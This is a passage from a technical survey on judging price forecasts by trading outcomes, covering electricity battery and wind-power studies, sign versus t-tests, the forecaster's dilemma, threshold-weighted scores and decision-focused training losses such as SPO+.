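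The same authors also tested real forecasts of hog prices from an econometric model, a time-series model and a group of agricultural experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, an imaginary trader followed whichever forecaster had the best record over the previous four quarters. The trader earned an average of $341 a quarter when the record was judged by MSE and $669 when it was judged by profit. When it was judged by certainty equivalent, which is the average profit minus a deduction for its variability, the trader earned between $669 and $911, depending on how much the trader disliked risk.

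This is weak evidence for choosing forecasters by profit. Four quarters is a very short record, and the trader had only three forecasters to choose from. Profit typically varied by $2,000 or more from quarter to quarter, so the differences could be luck.

Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, used three models to forecast exchange rates for 45 currency pairs. Profit was more strongly correlated with the hit rate than with the size of the errors. They also argued that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. Interest is one likely reason, since someone who borrows at 1% to hold a currency that pays 4% makes money even if that currency falls by 2%.

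### Where to sell wind power

The wind-turbine owner in the earlier example has to choose between selling power in the day-ahead auction and waiting for a later market. In *Day-Ahead vs. Intraday*, Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron (2019) tested forecasts for this decision in Germany, where the later market is the intraday market, and in Poland, where it is the balancing market. Their imaginary producer sold 1 MWh in every hour of 2017. They measured profit relative to selling everything in the auction, so a producer who always did that had a profit of zero by this measure.

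They compared regressions that forecast the prices or the spread with probit models, which estimate the probability that the later price will be higher. Some models made a separate decision for each hour, and others made one for the whole day. In Germany, the daily probit models earned the most.

| Strategy in Germany | Hit rate | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Always sell day-ahead | 51.1% | €0 |
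| Always sell intraday | 48.9% | €676 |
| Probit model with the best hit rate | 54.2% | at most €2,880 |
| Probit model with the highest profit | 50.1% | €3,100 |

The two probit models were similar. The first was fitted to the previous 91 days and used the spreads from two and seven days earlier, and the second was fitted to the previous 182 days and used only the spread from two days earlier. The more profitable one was right less often than a producer who never used a forecast. Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron explain that most spreads were close to zero, so predicting them correctly earned very little, and a few large spreads produced most of the profit. The Danish wind farm's bets also made most of their money on a few large spreads, though they were right only about half the time. The best German result was only 35 cents per MWh, about 1% of the average price.

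In Poland, the model with the best hit rate (57.3%) also earned the most, 84,191 zlotys, or about €19,800. But a producer who always sold in the balancing market earned 82,576 zlotys, only about 2% less, with a hit rate of 51.2%. Only seven of the 18 models that the paper lists by profit beat this fixed strategy. The hourly regressions that forecast the two prices separately reached hit rates of up to 53.2%, yet none earned more than 75,232 zlotys, about 9% less than the fixed strategy. A producer who switches to the auction because of a weak signal risks missing a spike in the balancing price.

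The results for the probit models depend on the probability cutoff. The usual rule is to wait for the later market when the predicted probability of a higher price there is above 0.5. Profits were higher with a cutoff of 0.4 in Germany and around 0.3 in Poland. The authors suggest that the models underestimated this probability in Poland.

The cutoff formula offers another explanation. In Poland the balancing price was higher in only 51.2% of hours, but it was higher by 9.4 zlotys on average, so the average positive spread must have been larger than the average negative one, which justifies a cutoff below one half. In Germany the average spread was only 8 cents. If a typical negative spread was €3, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.48, which doesn't explain why 0.4 did better. The German cutoff may simply have suited that year. The authors picked both cutoffs by looking at profits in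 the test year, which a producer in 2017 could not have done, so the probit models' profits are probably too high.

### A battery needs the right order of hours

A battery owner who trades in the day-ahead auction buys power in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones, so knowing which hours those will be matters much more than knowing the general level of prices. Suppose a day has only four hours, with prices of 20, 50, 30 and 80.

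| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE | Missed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 20 | 50 | 30 | 80 | | |
| First forecast | 50 | 80 | 60 | 110 | 30 | 0 |
| Second forecast | 35 | 55 | 30 | 70 | 7.5 | 10 |

The first forecast is 30 too high in every hour, but an owner who follows it buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 4, which is the best possible trade. The second is much closer to the actual prices, but its lowest price is in hour 3, so an owner who follows it pays 30 instead of 20.

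Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, built two measures that capture this difference. The first shows how closely the forecast matches the shape of the day's prices. For each day, they rank the 24 hours by forecast price and by actual price, calculate the correlation between the two rankings, and then average the correlations over days. In the four-hour example, the correlation is 1 for the first forecast and 0.8 for the second.

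The second measure is the missed price. If the forecast points to one hour as the cheapest and another as the dearest, it is

$$\left(P_{\text{chosen cheap hour}}-P_{\min}\right)+\left(P_{\max}-P_{\text{chosen dear hour}}\right),$$

where every P is an actual price.

They tested these measures on 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024. The forecasts came from three types of model, each with different amounts of training data and other variations. They calculated profit for two imaginary batteries, one that took an hour to charge fully and one that took three. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and battery profit across the forecasts, averaged over year-long windows.

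| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Shape of the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Missed price | −0.96 | −0.90 |

For every measure except shape, smaller is better, so a perfect guide to profit would have a correlation of −1.

The correlation between the missed price and profit had to be close to −1, because the missed price is almost the same thing as lost profit. The one-hour battery loses 2% of its energy when charging and 3% when discharging. Its owner therefore earns less than an owner who knew the prices, by 1.02 times the first bracket in the formula plus 0.97 times the second. The missed price is the sum of the two brackets, so it equals the owner's regret to within about 3%. This makes it a sensible score for a battery owner, but the correlation is not evidence that a separate property of forecasts predicts profit.

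The result for shape is more informative, because the ranking covers all 24 hours and the one-hour battery trades in only two of them. But the link weakened over time, with the correlation for the one-hour battery falling to 0.26 by the end of 2024. The correlation for another measure, the number of hours between the chosen and the best trading times, fell from 0.75 (ignoring its sign) to 0.1 within a year. Solar power had made middays about as cheap as nights, so a forecast could pick a cheap period many hours from the best one and cost the owner almost nothing.

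The low correlations for RMSE and MAE come from comparing fairly good forecasts. In 2022, the one-hour battery earned €129 per MWh with the average forecast, €116 with the worst and €143 with perfect foresight. The link between error and profit might well have been stronger if the pool had included some very bad forecasts.

In *Price Information Is Not Enough*, Le Roux-Tardif (2026) ran an experiment to separate the order of forecast prices from their accuracy. The test used 939 days of French day-ahead prices from 2024 to 2026 and a battery that can run for two hours at full power. It simulated forecasts by adding random errors to the actual prices. The benchmark was a battery owner who knew only the average price for each month and hour.

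| What the owner knew | Yearly revenue per MW |
|---|---|
| The exact prices | €61,100 |
| Only the correct order of the day's prices | €59,700 |
| The average price for the month and hour | €47,500 |
| Prices with errors of about €40, adjusted towards the average | €41,200 |
| Prices with errors of about €40, unadjusted | €31,000 |
| The exact prices, with the cheapest and dearest swapped | €28,600 |

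The seasonal average had an RMSE of €39.2, but an owner did worse with a forecast whose RMSE was €20. The break-even point was between €10 and €20, so a forecast had to be two to four times as accurate as the seasonal average before it was worth using. None of these owners lost money, but they earned less than they would have by trading on the same monthly averages every day.

Le Roux-Tardif's explanation is that the seasonal average usually ranks the hours by price roughly correctly, while independent random errors scramble the ranking. An owner who gets the ranking wrong buys at too high a price and sells at too low a price in the same trade. Across the tests, how closely the forecast ranking matched the actual one explained 99% of the variation in revenue.

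Real forecast errors are less harmful than these, because they tend to be similar in neighbouring hours and so disturb the order less. When Le Roux-Tardif made the errors persist from hour to hour, the break-even RMSE rose from about €10 to about €20, and the owner who adjusted the forecasts lost 17% of the possible gain over the seasonal average instead of 46%. The experiment shows that a forecast can have smaller errors than a seasonal average and still be worse to trade on. How often this happens with published forecasts is an open question.

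Le Roux-Tardif also proposes a score that takes every pair of hours in a day and checks whether the forecast has the right one as the dearer, weighting each pair by its price difference:

$$SR=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|y_j-y_i|\;\text{sgn}(x_j-x_i)\,\text{sgn}(y_j-y_i)}{\sum_{i<j}|y_j-y_i|}.$$

Here x is a forecast price, y is an actual price, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The price difference between two hours is a spread, so this is the size-weighted direction score applied to all the spreads in a day. In the four-hour example, the second forecast puts only hours 1 and 3 in the wrong order. Their prices differ by 10, and the differences across all pairs add up to 200, so the score is (190 − 10)/200 = 0.9. Le Roux-Tardif presents the score as a diagnostic to report beside revenue, and leaves open whether any proper score exists for the order of prices.

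### Training a model to avoid the wrong sign

If wrong directions are expensive, a model could learn to avoid them. Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, trained regressions on German day-ahead prices with several loss functions, the formulas that a model tries to make as small as possible on past data. One of these is new. For a forecast x and an actual spread y, the directional loss is

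$$L(x,y)=|y-x|+\max(0,\,-3xy).$$

The first term is the absolute error. The second is zero when the forecast and the outcome have the same sign, and otherwise grows with the size of their product. If the spread is +2, a forecast of +6 has a loss of 4 and a forecast of −2 has a loss of 4 + 12 = 16. Squared error is 16 for both. Serafin and Weron chose the factor of 3 arbitrarily.

They tested the models on a battery that could buy and sell 1 MWh once a day from 2021 to 2024. The owner traded only if the predicted spread, after energy losses, was above a threshold. They estimated that each cycle of charging and discharging caused €100 of battery wear, based on a price of €300,000 spread over 3,000 cycles. They also tried wear costs of €50 and zero.

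Models trained on the directional loss had some of the highest profits per trade and Sharpe ratios in most years and at most thresholds. They did not always lead on total profit. When a cycle cost €100 or €50, they made the most or nearly the most in 2023 and 2024. In 2022, when prices were highest and most volatile, a model trained on squared error made the most money. Serafin and Weron give the results as curves over a range of thresholds, so there is no single figure for the gain. At a cost of €100, trading was barely profitable in 2021 and 2023 even for the best models. When cycles were free, the models that traded most often made the most money.

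The directional loss probably helps more by moving forecasts towards zero than by predicting direction better. Take the rare jump from earlier (+10 with probability 0.3, otherwise −2), which a trader with a cost of 1 should buy. Under the directional loss, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 4.4, which rises by 4.6 for each unit the forecast moves up and by 8.6 for each unit it moves down. The best forecast is therefore 0, and a trader who follows it never buys. Any nonzero forecast risks the penalty for a wrong sign, so the loss pushes uncertain forecasts towards zero.

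The results fit this explanation. Models trained with the directional loss were consistently among those that traded least. Models trained to forecast low quantiles of the spread, which also trade rarely, did about as well on profit per trade. The balance between the two terms also depends on the units, because the penalty grows with the square of the scale while the absolute error grows in proportion to it. If the outcomes were a rare +0.1 and a usual −0.02 instead, the best forecast would be the median, −0.02.

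Serafin and Weron recommend profit per trade and the Sharpe ratio over total profit, which they say favours frequent trading. Profit per trade has the opposite bias, because it rewards a model for skipping trades that would have made a small gain. If the calculation includes all costs, total profit is the right measure for a risk-neutral owner.

In 2021, some models had a higher profit per trade than perfect foresight. This can happen when the threshold is below the cost, because the owner then enters some trades that lose money even if the forecast is right. With a threshold of €50 and a cost of €100, for example, an owner who knew that the spread would be €55 would trade and lose €45, while an owner whose model predicted €49 would stay out.

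### When smaller errors did go with higher profits

*Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal) found that larger forecast errors went with lower daily profits for a simulated battery energy storage system (BESS) trading on the German intraday market in 2023 and 2024. Without forecasts, the battery made whatever trades were profitable at the prices on offer. Forecasts of how prices would be distributed over the rest of the trading session also let it wait and leave an order at a better price.

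Using forecasts raised profits by up to 27% for two-hour batteries and up to 42% for four-hour batteries, but reduced them for one-hour batteries. Absolute and squared errors were both negatively correlated with daily profit, more strongly when the battery's orders were at more extreme prices.

The authors point out that studies such as that of Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski compare each model's average error with its average profit, whereas their own study compares errors and profits day by day. The two comparisons measure different things, and both results can be correct. Suppose forecasters F and G have the following errors and profits on two days.

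| | Error, day 1 | Profit, day 1 | Error, day 2 | Profit, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| G | 5 | 45 | 15 | 35 |

Both forecasters earn less on the day when their errors are larger, and across the four results the correlation between error and profit is −0.6. But G has the smaller average error, 10 against 15, and also the smaller average profit, 40 against 45. An owner can learn from a daily correlation that a bad forecast reduces profit, but not which forecaster to choose.

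The type of trading may also matter. In the day-ahead auction, a battery owner only needs to know how the hours rank by price, so a forecast that is too high all day does no harm if it ranks them correctly. In the intraday study, the forecast set the price at which the owner offered to trade. A sell order at too high a price goes unfilled, and the owner may have to close the position later on worse terms. Errors in the price level then cost money, and ordinary error measures detect them.

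In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka compared seven ways of choosing the past data used to train the same regression, in Germany, Spain and New England, for each year from 2021 to 2024. One method had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year, but never the highest total profit from battery trading. This seems to support the view that RMSE is useless for choosing a forecast, though the paper also has evidence against that view.

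However, the same method earned more than the simplest one in 11 of the 12 cases, although once by a single dollar. The simplest method trained on the last two years and had the highest RMSE in 11 of the 12 cases. Over the four years in Germany, it earned about €55,300, while the other six earned between €57,300 and €58,300. The method with the highest RMSE therefore also earned the least, but the others earned such similar amounts that their order may have been mostly luck.

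Error scores may also track profit better when they cover the whole day. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, forecast the joint distribution of all 24 hourly prices in Germany and Spain, and from it the distribution of a battery's daily profit. The method with generally the best probability scores also led to the best trading results, especially when running the battery had a cost. One of those scores, the energy score, is calculated from all 24 prices together, so it reflects how well a forecast captures the relationships between hours, which also affect the battery's profit.

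### Investment contests and prediction markets

The studies above apply a fixed trading rule to each forecast. In the M6 competition, which ran from early 2022 to early 2023, teams made their own investment decisions. Every four weeks, they gave the probability that each of 100 shares and exchange-traded funds would finish in the top fifth of returns, the second fifth, and so on, and they also chose a portfolio. The organisers, led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, scored the probabilities with the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories, and scored each portfolio by its return divided by the variability of that return.

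A team that gave each fifth a 20% probability could expect a score of 0.16, and the best team improved on this by only about 2%. Most teams scored worse than that simple forecast, and most portfolios did worse than the organisers' benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues found only a limited connection between the teams' forecasts and their investment decisions.

This is weaker evidence against probability scores than it may seem. Teams were free to ignore their own forecasts when investing, and they forecast only how the assets would rank against each other. A team that expected all prices to fall could profit by betting against the whole market, but its ranking forecast would not show that expectation.

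*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models estimate the probabilities of future events. It reports both probability scores and the returns from simulated bets on prediction markets. Many of the models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, had small calibration errors and promising returns, but they were slower than the market to take in new information as outcomes approached.

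A model's Brier score and its returns can lead to different rankings, and the difference has an exact form. Let p be the market price of a "yes" contract, f the forecast probability, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Then

$$(f-p)(y-p)=\tfrac12\left[(p-y)^2-(f-y)^2\right]+\tfrac12(f-p)^2.$$

The left side is the profit, before fees, of a trader who buys f − p contracts, or bets p − f contracts against the event if f is below p. The first term on the right is half the model's Brier score advantage over the market. The second is half the squared difference between f and p, which is never negative. So this rule makes money if the model has a better Brier score than the market, and also if the scores are equal and the forecast ever differs from the price.

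A model can make money even if its Brier score is worse than the market's. Suppose contracts cost 60 cents, the model gives a probability of 70%, and the events happen 63% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.238 for the model and 0.234 for the market. Buying still earns an average of 3 cents per contract, or 1.32 cents after Kalshi's fee of 1.68 cents. If the events happened 61% of the time, buying would earn 1 cent before the fee and lose money after it.

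The formula also holds for ordinary prices, where p is today's price, f is the forecast of tomorrow's price and y is tomorrow's actual price. So if two forecasters have the same MSE, the one whose forecasts are further from today's price earns more, as long as trading is free and the size of each trade is proportional to the predicted move.

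## What is lost by scoring only the decision

A trader who sizes each trade by the predicted move, as in the formula above, uses the whole forecast. A trader who can only buy one unit, sell one unit or wait uses much less of it, and so does any score that counts only that trader's results. Most objections to decision-based scores come from this loss of information.

### The price of keeping only the sign

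Suppose a researcher records how much more one forecaster earned than another each day and wants to know whether the difference is more than luck. The t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The sign test ignores the amounts, counts the days on which the first forecaster did better, and checks whether their share is too far from one half to be chance.

If the daily differences follow a normal distribution with a small mean μ and standard deviation σ, the t-statistic after n days is about μ√n/σ. The chance that the first forecaster does better on a given day is Φ(μ/σ), which for small μ is about ½ + μ/(σ√(2π)). The standard error of the share of such days is 1/(2√n), so the sign test's statistic is about

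$$\frac{\mu/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})}{1/(2\sqrt n)}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\mu\sqrt n}{\sigma}\approx 0.80\,\frac{\mu\sqrt n}{\sigma}.$$

The sign test needs π/2 = 1.57 times as many days to reach the same value, so its efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) finds the same figure for a newer family of tests and describes it as wasting every third observation. This ratio also explains the earlier gap between 2,200 forecasts for a test of direction and 1,400 for a test of profit.

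Scoring only the decision loses more when the event is rare. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey study, notes that turning answers on a scale into yes or no usually loses more when the cut is near one end of the scale than when it is at the median, because fewer observations carry any signal. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) finds that, in maps of disease, reducing a measurement to "ill" or "not ill" loses most when nearly everyone or nearly no one is ill.

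Sorting spreads into buy, do nothing and sell keeps more than the sign does, as long as the outer classes aren't too rare. If the spread is normal with a mean near zero and the threshold is k standard deviations, the classes keep this share of the information about the mean:

$$\frac{2\,\varphi(k)^2}{1-\Phi(k)},$$

where φ is the standard normal density. For a spread with a standard deviation of 5, the shares are as follows.

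| Threshold | Cases labelled "buy" or "sell" | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sign only) | 100% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 79% |
| 5 | 32% | 74% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% |

With a threshold of 10, a researcher needs about four times as many days as someone who uses the spreads themselves.

These figures assume normal data, and electricity prices are far from normal. *Minimax Optimality of Sign Test for Paired Heterogeneous Data* (2018) compares the sign test and the t-test when the standard deviation differs from one observation to the next and the average advantage grows in proportion to it. The sign test then has more power if the variance of the standard deviations, divided by the square of their mean, is at least π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. If the standard deviation is 10 in nineteen hours out of twenty and 100 in the twentieth, this ratio is 1.83. Compared with an ideal test that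 takes into account which hours are volatile, the sign test then has an efficiency of 64% and the t-test only 35%.

The sign test shows which forecaster wins more often, and the t-test shows which earns more on average. On the Danish price spread, one forecaster did better in the usual hours and the other in the expensive ones. A researcher who switched to the sign test to reduce the influence of spikes would therefore have measured more precisely which forecaster wins more often, when a trader needs to know which earns more.

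Threshold accuracy also counts near misses as full errors. With a trading cost of 2, a forecast of 1.9 and a spread of 2.1 fall in different classes, so the forecast counts as an error even though the trader missed a gain of only 0.1. A forecast of −10 when the spread is +10 also counts as one error, but its regret is 20. Scoring by regret distinguishes these cases, but regret still jumps when a forecast crosses the cost. Averaging regret over a range of costs smooths the jump. If the spread is 10 and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, the average regret is 4.15 for a forecast of 1.9 and 3.35 for a forecast of 2.1.

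### A ranking for one trader

A ranking of forecasters made at one trading cost need not hold at another. In Patton's example, the forecaster who saw frequent small moves was better for a trader with a cost of 0.5, but the one who saw rare crises was better for a trader with a cost of 1 or 2. A trader's own cost can also change, so a ranking could go out of date. For example, the gap between the buying and selling prices of Charter Communications shares varied from year to year.

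The battery can change as well as the costs. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) shows that a forecast can be perfect for one battery and poor for another. If a battery fills in one hour, the forecast only has to identify the cheapest and most expensive hours of the day, and its prices for the other hours can be almost anything in between.

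| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 10 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Forecast | 10 | 75 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 90 |

The owner of a one-hour battery buys in hour 1, sells in hour 6 and makes 80, the most possible. The owner of a two-hour battery buys in hours 1 and 3 and sells in hours 4 and 6. That earns 50 + 90 − 10 − 60 = 70, half of the 140 available from buying in hours 1 and 2 and selling in hours 5 and 6. The second owner could not have predicted this shortfall from the first owner's profits.

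How much this matters depends on who is evaluating the forecast. A trader with one battery and a stable cost has no reason to care how well a forecast would serve somebody else. Hirsch and Ziel accept that the case for ranking forecasts by results alone is strongest when the application is stable, and recommend a good general-purpose forecast when it isn't. An evaluator who serves many users can use a Murphy diagram to compare forecasters at each possible cost.

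### Judging forecasters only on the big days

People tend to judge forecasts after something dramatic has happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press credited the economists who had predicted it with superior skill. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over their failure to warn the public, though the scientists won their appeal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how much judging forecasts this way rewards the exaggeration described earlier, where a forecaster scored only on days of heavy rain got the best score by predicting heavy rain every day.

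In the experiment, each outcome is the sum of a signal with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and reports it. An "extremist" also knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it. A third forecaster doesn't know the signal and always forecasts 0.

| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
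| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's MSE is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but the lowest of the three over the largest 5% of outcomes. An outcome is usually extreme because the signal and the noise were both high, and nobody can forecast the noise. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is too high by only 1.17. For outcomes above about 1.9, the extremist is closer on average than the perfect forecaster.

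The problem disappears when the signal is strong. In this set-up the extremist wins on the largest outcomes only if noise makes up more than about 60% of the variance. The noise share in markets is well above that, since by the earlier calculation a forecaster with a hit rate of 53% explains less than 1% of the variance of price changes.

A trader makes the equivalent mistake by reviewing only the days with a trade-triggering event. The careful forecaster from the earlier example traded in 140 of the 200 hours with a large move and got 120 of those trades right, earning 720 − 200 = 520. Suppose an eager forecaster makes the same trades, but also trades in the other 60 hours and gets 40 of them right. With 160 good trades and 40 bad ones, the eager forecaster earns 960 − 400 = 560. In the 800 quiet hours, the careful forecaster made 160 needless trades and lost 320, while the eager one traded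 every hour and lost 1,600. Over all 1,000 hours, the careful forecaster made 200 and the eager one lost 1,040.

The bias can arise without anyone cheating. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that has run out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast had predicted the rush. Sorting past forecasts by what happened is enough to make even a well-calibrated forecast look too low on the busiest days.

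Using the forecast to choose which days to score is safer, and Lerch and colleagues recommend it for checking calibration. But it can still fail when two forecasters compete. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares a cheap forecasting system with an expensive one only when the cheap one predicts at least 20 mm of rain. The developers of the cheap system could then avoid the comparison by capping its forecasts at 19.9 mm.

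### Weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes

Giving extra weight to the important days causes the same trouble as dropping the others. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster does best by multiplying the honest probabilities by that weight and rescaling them to add up to one. In the rare-jump example, the outcome is +10 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7. If the evaluator gives jumps four times the weight, the forecaster does best by reporting a jump probability of 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7) = 63%. If only the jumps count, the forecaster does best by reporting 100%.

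The remedy is to put the weight on thresholds. A forecast distribution F gives, for any threshold z, a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) says how much the question "will the outcome exceed z?" matters, and every day answers every question. A quiet day is evidence about large moves too, because it shows that a large move didn't happen.

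Suppose someone evaluating forecasts of the rare jump cares only about thresholds from 2 to 10. An honest forecaster gives the jump a 30% chance and an exaggerator gives it 90%.

| | Score if it jumps | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (30%) | 3.92 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| Exaggerator (90%) | 0.08 | 6.48 | 4.56 |

The exaggerator does very well on the days with a jump but badly on the other 70%. In Lerch and colleagues' experiment, a score with all its weight above the 95th percentile restores the right order of the forecasters. The perfect forecaster gets 0.018, the one who knows nothing gets 0.019 and the extremist gets 0.575, where lower is better.

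Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy of this sort for point forecasts, but Taggart's method of splitting squared error by threshold, described earlier, has since provided one.

A weighted score doesn't find differences between forecasters any sooner than an unweighted one. When Lerch and colleagues tested a correct normal distribution against a wrong one with fatter tails, tests using weighted scores were generally no better at picking the right one than tests using unweighted scores. When the weight was far out in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score did much better. The theoretical reason is that when one of two forecast distributions is true, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to everything that happened, which is almost what the logarithmic score does. The reason to use a weighted score is that it measures performance at the thresholds somebody cares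 about.

### When profit can't tell forecasts apart

When two forecasters' predictions lead to the same trade, they earn the same profit. If their trades differ on only ten days, a comparison of their profits rests on ten observations, however long the record is. When most of the money comes from a few price spikes, the result may depend on two or three of them.

Hirsch and Ziel study how badly this affects the evaluation of probability forecasts. They trained seven models on German day-ahead prices from 2015 to 2018 and tested them up to the end of 2023. The simplest model drew its forecasts at random from past days, and the most elaborate predicted a full price distribution for each hour and how prices in different hours move together. They used each model's forecasts to run a simulated 10 MWh battery.

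Hirsch and Ziel first look at a popular trading rule that they found in seven earlier studies. The trader uses the median forecast to pick the cheapest and most expensive hours, then offers to buy in the cheapest hour at a price near the top of its forecast range and to sell in the most expensive hour at a price near the bottom of its range. In their version, either both trades go through or neither does.

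A forecaster can get a better score under this rule by overstating the uncertainty. Suppose the price averages 50 in a cheap hour and 100 in an expensive one, and the two prices are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10. If the trader sets the buying limit at the 90% quantile and the selling limit at the 10% quantile, an honest forecast leads to a trade on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of days. Ignoring energy losses, the average profit is 53.9 on those days and 43.7 over all days. If the forecaster claims a standard deviation of 20, the limits widen, the trade goes through on 99% of days, and the average profit over all days rises to 49.8. Almost every trade here is profitable, and with the honest forecast the trader misses about a fifth of them. When the two prices are closer together, exaggeration can reduce profit instead. The rule doesn't meet the condition for a proper score described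 earlier, because the trader doesn't take the action that would be best if the forecast were right.

Hirsch and Ziel then choose the battery's best trades under each forecast distribution. This removes the reward for dishonest forecasts, but many different forecasts still lead to the same trades. They show that a forecast can be arbitrarily far from the truth and still score the same as a perfect one, as in the six-hour example.

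When the battery was run to maximise expected profit, the models with the best probability scores also earned the most. The rankings by score and by profit differed when a cautious owner maximised the average profit on the worst days, for example the worst tenth. In these tests, each model also implies a profit that the owner should fall short of on only one day in ten. The table shows the results for the one-hour battery with one cycle a day.

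| Model | CRPS | Days below the level (10% intended) |
|---|---|---|
| Random past days | 56.3 | 7% |
| Regression with resampled past errors | 13.5 | 32% |
| Full distribution, with links between hours | 10.8 | 19% |

The regression earned the highest total profit when the owner focused on the worst tenth or quarter of days, but it badly understated the risk. The random draws had by far the worst CRPS, yet they gave surprisingly high Sharpe ratios, because the owner who followed them traded so cautiously that profits hardly varied.

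This result partly reflects a mismatch between the goal and the score. An owner who cares about bad days isn't trying to maximise total profit, so total profit is the wrong decision-based score for that owner and picks a model that takes too much risk. The right score would be the owner's own objective, the average of the worst tenth of days, but no score for that average alone is consistent. Evaluators have to score it together with the level that marks off the worst tenth.

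Hirsch and Ziel suggest a diagnostic that takes the trades one model recommends and checks how well every model predicted the range of profits from them. If another model's predictions are significantly better than those of the model that recommended the trades, the owner shouldn't trust the recommendation. In their tests, the full-distribution models gave the best predictions for every model's trades, including those of the regression that earned more.

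They advise combining strictly proper scores for the forecasts, diagnostics like this one for the decisions, and measures of profit. If all three agree, the evidence for a model is strong, and if they disagree, the pattern helps show what is wrong with it. This advice fits the earlier study of 192 price forecasts, where error measures predicted battery profits poorly but the missed price predicted them almost perfectly. A narrow score shows how well a forecast serves one use, so a forecaster still needs broad scores to know how it would do in another.

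### Training a model on the decision

A forecaster whose score depends on decisions might also train a model on them, which researchers call decision-focused learning. Regret is a poor training target, because most training methods change a model in small steps and check whether each step helps. A small change in a forecast usually doesn't change the trade, so the regret stays the same.

The best-known substitute is the SPO+ loss, which the operations researchers Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed. The name comes from "smart predict, then optimize". For forecast prices x and actual prices y it is

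$$\ell(x,y)=\Pi^*(2x-y)-2J(x,z^*)+\Pi^*(y).$$

Here Π* is the most anyone could earn at the given prices, z* is the trade that turned out to be best, and J(x, z*) is what that trade would have earned at the forecast prices. The formula is easier to read for a trader who can either buy one unit of a spread at cost c or wait. It then becomes

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\max(0,\;y+c-2x) & \text{if } y>c,\\ \max(0,\;2x-y-c) & \text{if } y\le c.\end{cases}$$

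If buying was right, the loss is zero only when the forecast is at least halfway from the cost to the actual spread. With a cost of 2 and an actual spread of 6, the forecast must be at least 4.

| Forecast | Regret | SPO+ loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 36 |

The SPO+ loss is never below the regret, and it changes gradually where the regret jumps. A forecast of 3 leads to the right trade but still has a loss of 2, because it exceeds the cost only slightly. Squared error is the same for forecasts of 12 and 0, although 12 leads to the best trade and 0 leads to no trade.

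*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) studies what happens to forecasts trained this way when a market has a price cap. An operator who knows that prices can't exceed the cap will naturally lower any higher forecast to the cap. This always brings the forecast closer to the outcome, but it can still lead to a worse trade.

In one example, a battery owner can buy energy in one period and sell it in the next, at a total cost of 4 and with no energy loss. Prices are capped at 10. The forecast is 7 and 14, and the actual prices turn out to be 5 and 10. The forecast spread of 7 is above the cost, so the owner trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Cutting the forecast of 14 to the cap lowers the MSE from 10 to 2, but it also reduces the forecast spread to 3, so the owner doesn't trade and earns 0.

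Decision-focused training makes this more likely. Adding the same amount to every price leaves the spreads unchanged, and for a battery without energy losses it leaves the best trades unchanged too, so the SPO+ loss does not penalize errors in the general price level. The forecast of 7 and 14 has an SPO+ loss of 0 before the cut and 3 after it. For a real battery, which loses some energy, the level matters a little, and in Mukherjee and Panda's data the SPO+ loss favoured a level that was slightly too high.

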